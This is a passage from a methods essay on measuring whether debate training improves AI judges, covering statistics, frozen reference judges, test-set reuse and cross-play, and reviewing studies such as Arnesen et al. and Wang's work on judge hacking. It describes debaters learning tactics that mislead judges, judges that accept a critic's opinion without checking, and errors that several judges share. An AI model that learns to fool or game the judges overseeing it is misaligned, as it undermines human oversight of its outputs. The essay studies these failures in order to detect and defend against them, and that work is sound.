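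A judge could also use the quotation labels as a shortcut, but they are not a reliable one. In one of the published debates, about a character who takes a companion to a prison in a flying machine, the key quotation for the correct answer is marked unverified, while every quotation for the wrong answer passed the check. A judge that had learned to back the side with fewer unverified quotations would have got this question wrong.

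The blind comparison also doesn't show whether the debate format helped. The arguments quote text from the passage that the blind judge never sees, so the 10.7-point gap measures the value of reading the arguments, including their quotations. A single debater, or a list of quotations with no argument, might have helped the judge just as much.

### How certain is a gain of 4.6 points?

An accuracy p measured on n independent judgments has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 judgments, that is 1.98 points for the untrained judge and 1.86 for the final one. The standard error of the difference is

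√(1.98² + 1.86²) = 2.72 points

so the gain of 4.6 points is about 1.7 standard errors. A difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up about 9% of the time if the judge had not changed. The usual threshold is 5%, or 1.96 standard errors. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes this earlier work as having "failed to show significant increases in evaluator accuracy".

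That calculation is probably too harsh, because it treats the two judges as if they had answered different questions. Both judged the same 500, and most questions are either easy enough for both or hard enough to defeat both. Only the questions on which the judges differ carry information about the gain. If the final judge alone was right on g questions and the untrained judge alone was right on l, then

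gain = (g − l)/n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

A gain of 4.6 points is a net 23 questions out of 500. Its weight as evidence depends on how many questions changed hands to produce it:

| Only the final judge right | Only the untrained judge right | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 81 | 2.7 points | 1.7 |
| 62 | 39 | 2.0 points | 2.3 |
| 37 | 14 | 1.4 points | 3.3 |

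The first row shows what two unrelated judges would produce. Two snapshots of one model should be closer to the second or third row, but the published averages don't show which, so it is worth saving the verdict on every question.

Each accuracy figure for the debate-reading judge must average more than 500 verdicts, because 500 verdicts can only give accuracies in steps of 0.2 points, which rules out 73.1%. The update does describe the figures as pooled over all the debaters tested. If there were six debaters, there would be 3,000 verdicts. Treating these as independent would cut the standard error of the gain to 1.1 points, and the gain would appear to be four standard errors. But 1.1 points is too small, because the six debates on each question share the same passage and the same tempting wrong answer.

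The remedy is to compute, for each question, the share of debaters with which the final judge was right minus the same share for the untrained judge. The standard error of the gain is s/√500, where s is the standard deviation of the 500 differences. If the two judges' verdicts were unrelated and each judge gave one verdict per question, s would be 0.61. Comparing the judges on the same questions and averaging over debaters both tend to lower s, and the gain exceeds two standard errors once s is below about 0.51. If several questions share a passage, the differences should be averaged by passage instead, which usually makes the standard error larger.

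The controls are noisy too. The gap between the debate-reading judge and the blind one widened by 4.8 points during training, but that number is calculated from four uncertain figures. If they are independent, its standard error is 4.0 points, so the widening is only 1.2 standard errors. The gap at step 50 was 10.7 points, or 3.8 standard errors. There is therefore strong evidence that the final judge uses the arguments, but much weaker evidence that it uses them better than the untrained judge did.

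By the same formulas, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4.6 points at the 5% threshold requires about 1,370 test questions if the two judges' verdicts are unrelated, 730 if they differ on 20% of questions and 360 if they differ on 10%. These numbers don't account for variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed might have gained 2 points or 7, and measuring that variation requires more runs.

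### The judge without a critic

When one debater proposes an answer and another criticises it, a judge can do well while ignoring the critic if it is good at checking answers on its own. The control is to show the judge only the question and the proposed answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made the most careful use of this control so far in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They didn't train any models. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges, mostly from the same family, and gave them 976 competitive programming problems or the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. The critic could agree with the proposer. The judge decided whether the proposed answer was correct under four conditions: seeing the answer alone, the answer and the proposer's defence (consultancy), the answer and the critic's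 opening statement, or a full debate including rebuttals.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "wrong" verdicts. The F1 for "correct" verdicts is the harmonic mean of the share of those verdicts that are right and the share of correct answers that receive one. The F1 for "wrong" verdicts is calculated the same way. Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on three of the five pairings. With a simpler judge prompt, one of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 points. The researchers treat that figure as the more robust estimate for that pairing, so the gains on these three pairings range from roughly 7 to 16 points. On the other two pairings, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points.

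Elasky and colleagues measured the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which estimates by simulation what a formula would calculate from the per-question differences. A program draws a new set of problems from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the two formats on that set. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the confidence interval. The interval is 10.5 to 17.8 points for the 14-point gain on 976 programming problems, and 6.1 to 22.7 points for the 14-point gain on 120 puzzles. For the two pairings without a gain, they calculate that the smallest effect they could have reliably detected was 3 to 5 points, so a small benefit remains possible.

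In the pairings that gained, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could with the answer alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic's advantage was about zero, and the judges often stopped checking answers themselves. Reviewers who read a sample of the correct verdicts found that one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it summarised the critic's opinion instead. In the pairings that gained, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases. Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those whose critiques didn't help, so this ability did not predict which pairings would gain.

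With only five pairings, and with both conditions failing together in the same two, the data can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues say as much. Their later post adds mathematics, and there the choice of control makes a large difference. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores, in points out of 100:

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Full debate |
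|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
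| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss on mathematics among the pairings that debate helps, because debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points. But the judge does slightly better with the answer alone than with the debate, because the proposer's defence misled the judge and the critic only reversed the effect. For the first Qwen pairing on mathematics, debate gains 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over the answer alone. The gains on puzzles and code hold in both comparisons. They also hold under a different metric. When a commenter suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, the researchers recalculated with balanced accuracy and found gains of 13 to 14 points over consultancy on the same three pairings.

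A co-trained judge's answer-alone score has to be measured at every checkpoint, because it will change during training. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge on the programming problems with the 122B model, which is as strong as the debaters. The score with the answer alone rose from 66.1 to 80.1, while the score with the critic's opening statement stayed at about 84.7. The critic's contribution fell from 18.5 points to 4.6, although the judge had become much better. A shrinking gap during training may therefore mean that the judge has improved, so it has to be read alongside the two scores.

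The critic also changes in debate training. In this study it was free to agree and was not rewarded for persuading anyone, so its opinion was informative. The judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's own, and the later post acknowledges that the judges were probably often accepting its opinion without checking it. In debate training, the critic is rewarded for getting answers rejected. Kenton and colleagues saw Bob concede frequently early in training and hardly ever later on. Once a critic objects to everything, the judge can learn only from the content of its objections, not from its verdict.

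The scam-detection study by Wang and colleagues shows that much of a trained judge's improvement can be unrelated to debate. Their judge classified 82.3% of the test videos correctly before training. After training, it classified 93.4% correctly with a debate and 93.3% without one, a difference of about one video out of 1,324. The debate did seem to help on 543 harmless videos with features that resemble a scam, where it reduced false alarms from 6.1% to 4.4%. But that is a difference of about nine videos, or only 1.3 standard errors if the two rates are treated as coming from independent samples.

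Wang and colleagues tested the trained judge with the debate removed, whereas Anthropic trained a separate blind judge. Removing the debate avoids training a second judge, but a judge trained only on debates may do worse when there is no debate, which would make debate look more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by also training the judge on examples without a debate, for a quarter of the training videos.

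### Wearing out the test questions

Reusing the same questions at every checkpoint makes comparisons more precise, as the pairing calculation showed, but gradually makes the questions a less reliable test. The simplest cause is choosing the best score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent error of 1.9 points. The highest score will on average be 2.9 points above the true value, which is more than half of Anthropic's gain. In practice the inflation is smaller, because checkpoints tend to fail on the same hard questions and so partly share their errors. Anthropic largely avoided this inflation by reporting all three snapshots.

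Kenton and colleagues chose the peak of each run somewhat cautiously, by averaging over three neighbouring steps and picking the step where the lower end of the estimated range was highest. They could have found each peak on half of the validation problems and reported its accuracy on the other half, to avoid scoring it on the same data they used to find it. This would have made the standard error about 40% larger.

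Choosing between checkpoints overfits the test questions less than the design decisions made over a whole project do. Researchers repeatedly check the test score and then adjust the judge's prompt or the word limit. Each decision passes a little information about the test answers into the design, even though nobody trains on them. In an extreme case, 100 judges toss a coin for every verdict on the same 500 two-choice questions, and the researchers reverse all the verdicts of any judge that scores below 50%. A majority vote of the 100 will then be right on about 64% of these questions and 50% of any others. Elasky and colleagues mention limiting the number of prompt revisions to reduce this overfitting.

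Reserving a final test set until the end is the most dependable remedy, but it leaves fewer questions for training. Anthropic had 2,086 questions in all. A final test would need 730 if the judges differ on 20% of questions. Setting those aside, along with 350 for selection, would have left about 1,000 for training the judge instead of 1,586. Using new questions for every evaluation would be better still, but someone has to write and check them.

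If the researchers fix the number of comparisons in advance, they can correct for it statistically. With 20 planned comparisons, the simplest correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard errors, and they need nearly twice as many questions to keep the same chance of detecting a gain. The correction doesn't cover decisions that depend on earlier results, and most projects make such decisions.

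*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a method for that case, called Thresholdout. The researchers never see the held-out data. They ask a program for a quantity, such as a new judge's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two figures agree to within a threshold, the program returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out answers. If they disagree, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that no single held-out question can much affect the program's results.

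When the noise is large enough for the privacy condition to hold, the chance that a reported quantity is misleading by τ or more is at most

6 × e^(−τ²n)

where n is the number of held-out questions. With 500 questions and an error of 5 points, the formula gives 1.7, which as a probability guarantees nothing. Getting it down to 5% takes about 1,900 questions, against about 740 for the corresponding guarantee on a test used only once. For an error of 2 points it takes about 12,000. These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary reuse usually does less harm than they allow for, but they give an idea of the scale.

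Thresholdout is also a poor fit for a co-trained judge. It uses some of its budget whenever training and held-out scores disagree, and a judge that has seen the answers to its training questions will probably score higher on those at most checkpoints. A team could avoid this by comparing the locked set with the selection set, which the judge has never trained on, but that again needs more questions. With only a few thousand questions to divide, a locked final set is the better choice.

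## Using a frozen judge as a fixed reference

A locked test set keeps the questions the same across checkpoints, but the judge and the debaters both keep changing. Three common methods hold one of them fixed, and each measures something different.

| Measurement | What stays fixed | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference judge | One frozen judge, which reads debates by each new debater checkpoint | Whether the debates have become easier or harder for that judge | Whether the co-trained judge's gains would hold against other debaters |
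| Stored debates | One set of old debates, which each new judge checkpoint reads | Whether the judge has become better at those debates | How the judge copes with the current debaters |
| Control run | The judge, throughout a second training run | How much co-training changed the outcome | Why it did |

In the accuracy table A(i, j), each row is a reference judge and each column is a stored set of debates. A control run produces a separate table because its debaters train against a different judge and learn different habits.

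### Scoring new debaters with an old judge

The simplest reference is a copy of the judge from before the run. Using it adds little work, because testing the current judge already requires fresh debates at each checkpoint, and the copy only has to read the same ones.

Suppose the co-trained judge goes from 75% to 80% over a run while the frozen copy, reading the same debates, goes from 75% to 70%. In the model accuracy = σ(s − m), the copy's skill s stays at 1.10, so the debaters' power to mislead, m, must have risen by 0.25. The co-trained judge gained five points against harder debates, and its skill is now 0.54 above the copy's. If the copy had instead risen to 82% while the co-trained judge still went from 75% to 80%, the debates would have become easier, and the co-trained judge would be doing slightly worse on them than the judge it started as.

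The lead of 0.54 may still be partly or wholly tracking, because both judges read only the current debaters' arguments.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael used a fixed judge for the main result of *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the 2024 study that first found a gain from debate training. They started with GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with a consultant 72% of the time even though consultants argued for the right answer only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from two earlier studies of debate and consultancy, then made no further changes to it. The debaters came from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model, which first imitated existing debate transcripts and then learned from self-play. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, a program played both out to the end of the debate, and training pushed the model towards the speech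 that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

On 433 QuALITY questions, the judge was about 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge was no more accurate with them after training than before. The judge never trained on any of these models' speeches, so the gain must come from changes in the debaters. For example, the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story.

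The reported p-value for the 4-point gain is below one in a million. With one verdict on each of 433 questions, the gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so the calculation presumably pools many debates per question. Debates on the same question are not independent, so the trend, though probably real, is less certain than the p-value implies.

A fixed judge also let them compare formats on equal terms. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge was right 68% of the time in ordinary consultancy and 77% in debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from showing the judge both sides, and very little came from the debaters answering each other. Kenton and colleagues also used a frozen judge for their comparison in 2026.

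### Scoring new judges on old debates

To measure the judge, researchers store a set of debates on held-out questions, usually by the debaters from the start of the run, and have each checkpoint of the judge give verdicts on them. Every checkpoint reads the same debates, so any difference between their verdicts comes from changes in the judge or randomness in its verdicts. The paired comparison from the previous section applies here too.

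A rising score on stored debates is the best single piece of evidence that a judge has learned something beyond the habits of its current opponents, but it can mislead in both directions. Because the starting debaters are related to the current ones, a judge that has learned their shared habits may do well on both. A judge that has adapted to debaters who quote heavily may do worse on old debates with few quotations, even if it now judges current debates much better. The stored debates also become too easy. In the invented table from the first section, the final judge scored 89% against the original debaters, which leaves little room to show further progress.

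In a recent example from outside debate, *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) trained a verifier to decide whether a caption matches an image. One model plays every role. As the "Mutator", it changes a detail in a correct caption, for instance turning four divers into five. As the verifier, it decides whether the altered caption fits the image and explains why. As the "Repairer", it uses the explanation to correct the caption, which the verifier then checks again. The verifier's verdicts provide the reward. Because all the roles share one set of weights, every update also changes the verifier, which makes this an extreme form of co-training.

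Huang and colleagues tested the model on a fixed set of captions before and after training, using labels from outside the training loop. The verifier's accuracy rose 7.8 points, from 75.8% to 83.6%. In new episodes of the mutate-and-repair game, its share of correct verdicts rose 13.2 points, from 71.5% to 84.7%. If each version of the model generated its own episodes, as the description suggests, the second gain mixes a better verifier with a change in the captions it judged. The Mutator's edits became cleaner (the share that were valid rose from 82.4% to 92.1%), and a clean error is probably easier to spot. The fixed set is therefore the better guide to the verifier itself, although the researchers acknowledge that the paper omits some settings of the audit.

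### Repeating the run with the judge frozen

To find out whether co-training was worth doing, researchers have to run the training twice, because neither a row nor a column shows this. Both runs use the same starting point, questions, number of steps and settings, but the judge's updates are switched off in one. Huang and colleagues did this with a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B. They report two average benchmark scores, one for "compositional" tests of fine details in captions and one for broader tests of understanding images.

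| Training | Compositional average | Broader average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.22 | 58.77 |
| Verifier frozen | 85.12 | 59.81 |
| Separate external verifier, also frozen | 86.07 | 60.54 |
| Verifier trains along with the other roles | 86.85 | 61.03 |

Freezing the verifier lowered the first average by 1.73 points and the second by 1.22. The run with the frozen verifier still achieved about half of the full improvement, so comparing only the first and last rows would make co-training's contribution look about twice as large as it was.

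The external verifier reduces that contribution further. When a different frozen model gave the verdicts, the loss from freezing fell to 0.78 and 0.49 points. So more than half of the apparent benefit of co-training may come from having a better verifier, and a verifier that never changes can supply most of that benefit. Repeating the full training with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.27 on the compositional average, which is a rough estimate at best. If the frozen runs vary as much, the 1.73-point loss is about 4.5 standard errors and the 0.78-point loss only about 2.

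We also learn little from the averages about how good the verifier is as a judge. Several of the benchmarks require the model to choose between two captions, which hides whether it tends to accept wrong captions or reject correct ones. The averages also mix large gains with small ones. The full method gained 7.25 points on ARO, a test of attributes and relations, but only 1.22 on FG-OVD, a test of fine-grained object recognition. Neither average includes ViVerBench, a benchmark from a paper on general-purpose visual verifiers, where the trained model scored about two points below the untrained one, averaged over three runs. The fixed-set audit would have been more informative, but it covers only the untrained model and the full method, not the frozen runs.

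The verifier's own pass rate doesn't help much either. It rose from 36% to 63% during training, and its correlation with both averages was above 0.9. But there are only six checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate that strongly. Between steps 450 and 600, the pass rate rose by ten points while the broader average fell slightly. Huang and colleagues also warn that a verifier that shares weights with the models it judges can reinforce its own mistakes.

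If the final judges of a debate run and its control run each score their own debaters, the comparison is between two diagonal cells from different tables, and the debaters may account for the difference. Proposal accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a judge. Two-choice debates with assigned sides have no proposal accuracy, but an outside reference judge can read the debates from both runs.

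A co-trained judge sees correct answers during the run that a control judge frozen from the start does not, so the difference between the runs includes the effect of seeing those answers. A fairer control would fine-tune the judge on the same labelled questions beforehand and then freeze it, much as Arnesen and colleagues did. Any remaining difference would come from learning *while* the debaters change.

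Another control replaces the judge with the known answers, to check that the training recipe can work at all. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on grade-school mathematics problems against several frozen judges that couldn't see the correct answers. Average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings, although the judges accepted more and more of the solutions. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward was at fault for that model. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the known answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

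Changes in sampling are also easy to mistake for improvement. In Wang's runs, accuracy on the solutions generated during training rose a lot, in one case from 23% to 47%. But in the runs Wang examined, most of that rise came from the model's random samples moving closer to what was already its most likely answer. When the model gave only that answer, it was no more accurate than before. Test debates should therefore use the same sampling settings at every checkpoint and in every run.

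### An experiment in which freezing the judge changed the conclusion

A 2026 experiment with images compared debate with consultancy, once with a frozen judge and once with a judge that learned from the debates, and the results were very different. The experiment builds on a game from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original proposal, in which a weak judge has to classify an image while seeing only a few of its pixels.

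The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. They used three image collections with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each, which removes the simple statistical differences between classes so that a linear classifier can only guess. The frozen judge was a small neural network trained to classify images from four random cells. On raw MNIST, it was right about 61% of the time when shown four random cells.

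In consultancy, a single agent names a class and picks the four cells that best support it. In debate, the first agent names a class, and the two agents then take turns revealing cells. The second tries to lower the judge's confidence in that class. In both, a program rather than a trained model chooses the agents' moves by searching every possible play for the best one against the judge. The measure is proposal accuracy, the share of images for which the agent names the correct class.

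To vary the agents' strength, the researchers used quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options and picks at random from the top k. When k is 1, the agent plays perfectly. When k covers all the options, the agent picks cells at random and names the class the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. This averaging works surprisingly well with a weak judge, so even the "zero-strength" agent does far better than a judge with one look at the image.

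| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

With the frozen judge, consultancy got worse as the agent became stronger, losing between 3.1 and 22.8 points, while debate changed little. With the agent at full strength, debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images, by about 5 to 23 points, which looks like strong support for debate.

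Debate did little better than random cells. When both agents had the same strength, its best margin was 2.9 points, and on four of the six sets the margin was under one point. The second agent mainly stopped the first from finding the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. Debate's results were even weaker on judge accuracy, where consultancy was ahead on four of the six sets when each format was at its best strength.

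The researchers then trained judges on the plays that each format actually produces. At each step the agents found the best play they could against the current judge, and the judge adjusted its weights to predict the true class from that play. These judges also saw which class the agent had named. For comparison, here are the results with both kinds of judge, using two-turn debates under the same scoring rule:

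| Images | Format | Frozen judge | Judge trained on the format's plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Consultancy | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| MNIST | Debate | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | Consultancy | 50.6% | 75.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | Debate | 73.3% | 75.4% |

Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Under other scoring rules, debate reached 94.0% to 94.1% on MNIST, about the same as consultancy, and four-turn debates did worse, at 88% to 89%. On whitened FashionMNIST, training the judge raised accuracy by about 25 points with consultancy but by only 2 with debate.

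The frozen judge had learned from random cells, not cells selected to mislead it. It treated a corner that looked like part of an 8 as ordinary evidence for an 8, even when an agent had searched thousands of combinations to find it. A judge that trains on selected evidence learns to discount it. Debate had protected the frozen judge from its weakness, so once training removed that weakness, the second agent no longer helped. The trained judge mostly believed the class that the agent named. This worked because training penalized the judge for trusting a claim when the cells showed it was false, so agents mostly told the truth in order to be believed.

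The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Searching every play against a judge that changes at each step would be too slow, so in the trained experiments the agents considered only 1,296 candidates per image. The trained judges also had a different network. A weaker search alone would help consultancy, and these differences may be why debate on MNIST dropped by two points. Running the frozen judge against the same limited search would have shown how much of the change they explain. They could explain some of the 25-point rise, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

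For someone who plans to use a frozen judge in practice, the frozen-judge comparison is still the relevant one, and it favours debate. But it is not evidence for co-trained judges. It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, where debaters can explain things in words and judges may be too weak to learn to discount every trick.

In one failed variant, the judge was trained only to say whether the agent's named class was correct. The judge's training error fell steadily, as it would in a successful run, so it gave no sign that proposal accuracy in most of these runs had collapsed to about 10%, the level of guessing. Presumably a judge that sees mostly false claims can say "no" every time and usually be right.

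### Why this judge could not go round in circles

Training was stable in the image experiment, but this says little about co-trained language models, because the image agents have no weights of their own. A program recalculates their best play for each new judge, so the play depends only on the image and the judge's weights θ. The judge's error can then be written as a single function:

L(θ) = average over images of ℓ(θ, play(image, θ))

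where ℓ is the judge's error on one play. θ appears twice, once in how the judge reads the play and once in which play the agents choose. Each training step takes account only of the first. That is nearly always enough, since the agents choose from a finite list and a tiny change in the judge usually leaves their choice as it was. So each step moves downhill on L, and something that only ever moves downhill can't return to where it started.

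With two learners there is no single hill. The standard toy example is a game with payoff x × y, in which one player adjusts x to lower the payoff and the other adjusts y to raise it. With steps of size η, the updates are

x → x − ηy and y → y + ηx

Each pair of steps multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 and slowly move away from it. If the second player always chose the y between −1 and 1 that was the best reply to the current x, the first would face a payoff of |x| and would move x towards zero. Trained debaters also learn in small steps, so a judge trained alongside them can lose and regain the same skills, even if a judge that faces perfect replies doesn't.

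The argument has a gap even for the image experiment, because the error can jump upwards when the agents switch from one play to another. For example, an agent may be indifferent between showing cells that make a 3 look like a 3 and cells that make it look like an 8, but the judge's error is very different in the two cases. The researchers report no instability in practice.

### When the reference itself goes wrong

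A frozen reference judge can become less reliable as the debates drift from the kind it was trained on. In the 2024 study, the fixed judge should have sided with consultants half the time. It sided with the earliest ones only 36% of the time and with the fully trained ones about 50% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that it sided with the early consultants too rarely because it was trained on transcripts by humans and GPT-4-Turbo, and a small model's early speeches were less skilful or just looked different. If so, some of the consultants' apparent gain in persuasiveness came from writing more like the judge's training transcripts. Some of the gain in accuracy with debaters could have the same cause.

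The problem also occurs outside training runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the judge agreed with them only 51.9% of the time using the same prompt, so the 80% figure would have greatly overstated its reliability as a reference.

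Debaters can also learn tactics that work on judges they were not trained against. The recent evidence is mixed, and it comes from models that argue for their own answers without a critic. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models to give answers to grade-school mathematics problems that the same models, acting as judges, would accept. After this training, judges from other developers and larger judges from the same developer also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

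Wang found much less transfer. The measure was the "fooled fraction",

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted before training and FPR the share it accepts afterwards. When h is 0 nothing has changed, and when it is 1 the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wrong answers that had fooled the smallest judge from the Qwen family hardly fooled a Llama judge at all. Those that had fooled two larger Qwen judges worked on it partly, with h between 0.07 and 0.36. The study is small, with two to four runs per pairing and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and an AI model ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. The safest conclusion is that some tactics transfer and others don't, and that nobody can yet tell in advance which will.

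If a tactic works only on the training judge, a frozen reference judge won't reveal it, so the debaters will look harmless. If it works on both, the reference will make the same error as the training judge. When the correct answers are known, this shared error shows up as a drop in the reference's accuracy. If we record only who won, the debaters would look better instead. Because judges can share errors, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right, even when one is much stronger than the other.

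Arnesen and colleagues checked their result with a second judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training for debate. Across the debater checkpoints, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants it was 0.51, which suggests that consultants had learned what worked on one judge. The debaters' tactics carried over to the second judge, but the correlation doesn't show whether those tactics were honest. The evidence on honesty is judge accuracy, which did rise for debate.

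Some warning signs are easy to check for during a run:

| What the researchers observe | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's score on *stored* debates changes | Someone has altered the prompt or software, or the company hosting the model has updated it | Stop and find the change before using any other figure |
| The reference does well on stored debates but its J, the gap between its true-positive and false-positive rates, shrinks on new ones | The debaters have become more misleading, or the new debates are unlike anything the reference can read reliably | Compare with a second reference and read some of the new transcripts |
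| Two references disagree about whether the debaters have changed | Some tactics fit one judge in particular | Read the debates on which their verdicts differ |
| Every reference accepts more proposals, but no more of them are correct | The judges share a weakness | Add a reference that works differently |

For the first check, researchers only need to rescore the stored debates each time they use the reference. The check matters most for judges accessed through a company's API. These judges can change or disappear during a long project, so a reference with downloadable weights is safer.

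The usual remedy for the other problems is to use several references, which should come from different developers and have different amounts of training on debates. Size alone is a poor way to choose them. In Wang's experiments, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, ended up with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 when small models trained against them.

Reporting each reference judge separately is better than combining them into one vote. In Zhou's panel, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers after training. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. The actual figure was 55%, because they tended to be fooled by the same answers. Even independent judges with those rates would have made a bad panel, and a single combined figure would have hidden that one judge was much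 harder to fool than the others.

A reference judge that reaches its verdict by a different method can help more than a second judge of the same kind. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. The method works only on questions the judge can solve alone. Debate is meant for harder questions, but the method is still a useful check on an easier subset.

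During a long run, the researchers may eventually have to retire a reference because the debates have become too different from those it can judge. They can train a new one on more recent debates, but its scores will not be comparable with the old one's. To see how far the scores differ, they can have both references judge the same debates for a few checkpoints before retiring the old one. The old reference's verdicts are also worth keeping, in case the new one turns out to have learned the debaters' habits.

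## Playing judges and debaters from different checkpoints against each other

Testing a reference judge fills one row of the accuracy table, and testing judges on a set of stored debates fills one column. Cross-play, which tests a model from one checkpoint against models from another, fills the remaining cells. With the full table, researchers can work out how much of a change in same-checkpoint accuracy comes from the judge and how much comes from the debaters. They can also see whether the judge's gains hold against debaters from other points in the run.

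### Filling the table

The training program has to save the judge and the debaters at the same steps, starting before the first update. Storage is cheap, and recovering a missing checkpoint means repeating the run, so it makes sense to save many checkpoints even if only a few will be tested. Because a judge with a different prompt is in effect a different judge, the program should save the prompts and sampling settings along with the weights.

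Each saved debater then argues every held-out question against a copy of itself, and each saved judge reads every debate. One set of debates per debater checkpoint is enough, because the judge doesn't speak until the end. (If the judge could question the debaters, every cell would need debates of its own.) With ten checkpoints and 500 questions, the main designs cost this much:

| Design | Cells | Debates to write | Verdicts to collect |
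|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only (the usual curve) | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Corners: first and last judge, first and last debaters | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Band: each judge with debaters at most one checkpoint away | 28 | 5,000 | 14,000 |
| Full grid | 100 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

If writing a debate takes twenty times as much compute as judging it, the full grid takes only 43% more compute than the diagonal. If the judge reasons at such length that writing a debate takes only twice as much compute as judging it, the full grid takes four times as much as the diagonal, and the designs that use less compute become attractive. A team can also start with the corners and fill in other cells later, as long as it has kept the checkpoints and the debates.

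All of these matches should use the questions set aside for choosing between checkpoints. The corner cells can be repeated once on the locked final set.

### Three runs with different histories

In the three invented tables below, rows are judges and columns are debaters, with the oldest first. All figures are percentages.

**Real gain**

| | Debaters 1 | Debaters 2 | Debaters 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
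| **Judge 1** | 70 | 64 | 58 |
| **Judge 2** | 74 | 70 | 65 |
| **Judge 3** | 79 | 75 | 71 |

**Tracking**

| | Debaters 1 | Debaters 2 | Debaters 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 70 | 61 | 62 |
| **Judge 2** | 61 | 72 | 61 |
| **Judge 3** | 62 | 61 | 74 |

**Easier debaters**

| | Debaters 1 | Debaters 2 | Debaters 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| **Judge 2** | 70 | 74 | 78 |
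| **Judge 3** | 70 | 74 | 78 |

Same-checkpoint accuracy starts at 70% in all three runs and rises to 71% in the first, 74% in the second, and 78% in the third. But the judge improved most in the first run and not at all in the third, so ranking the judges' improvement by these gains would give exactly the wrong order.

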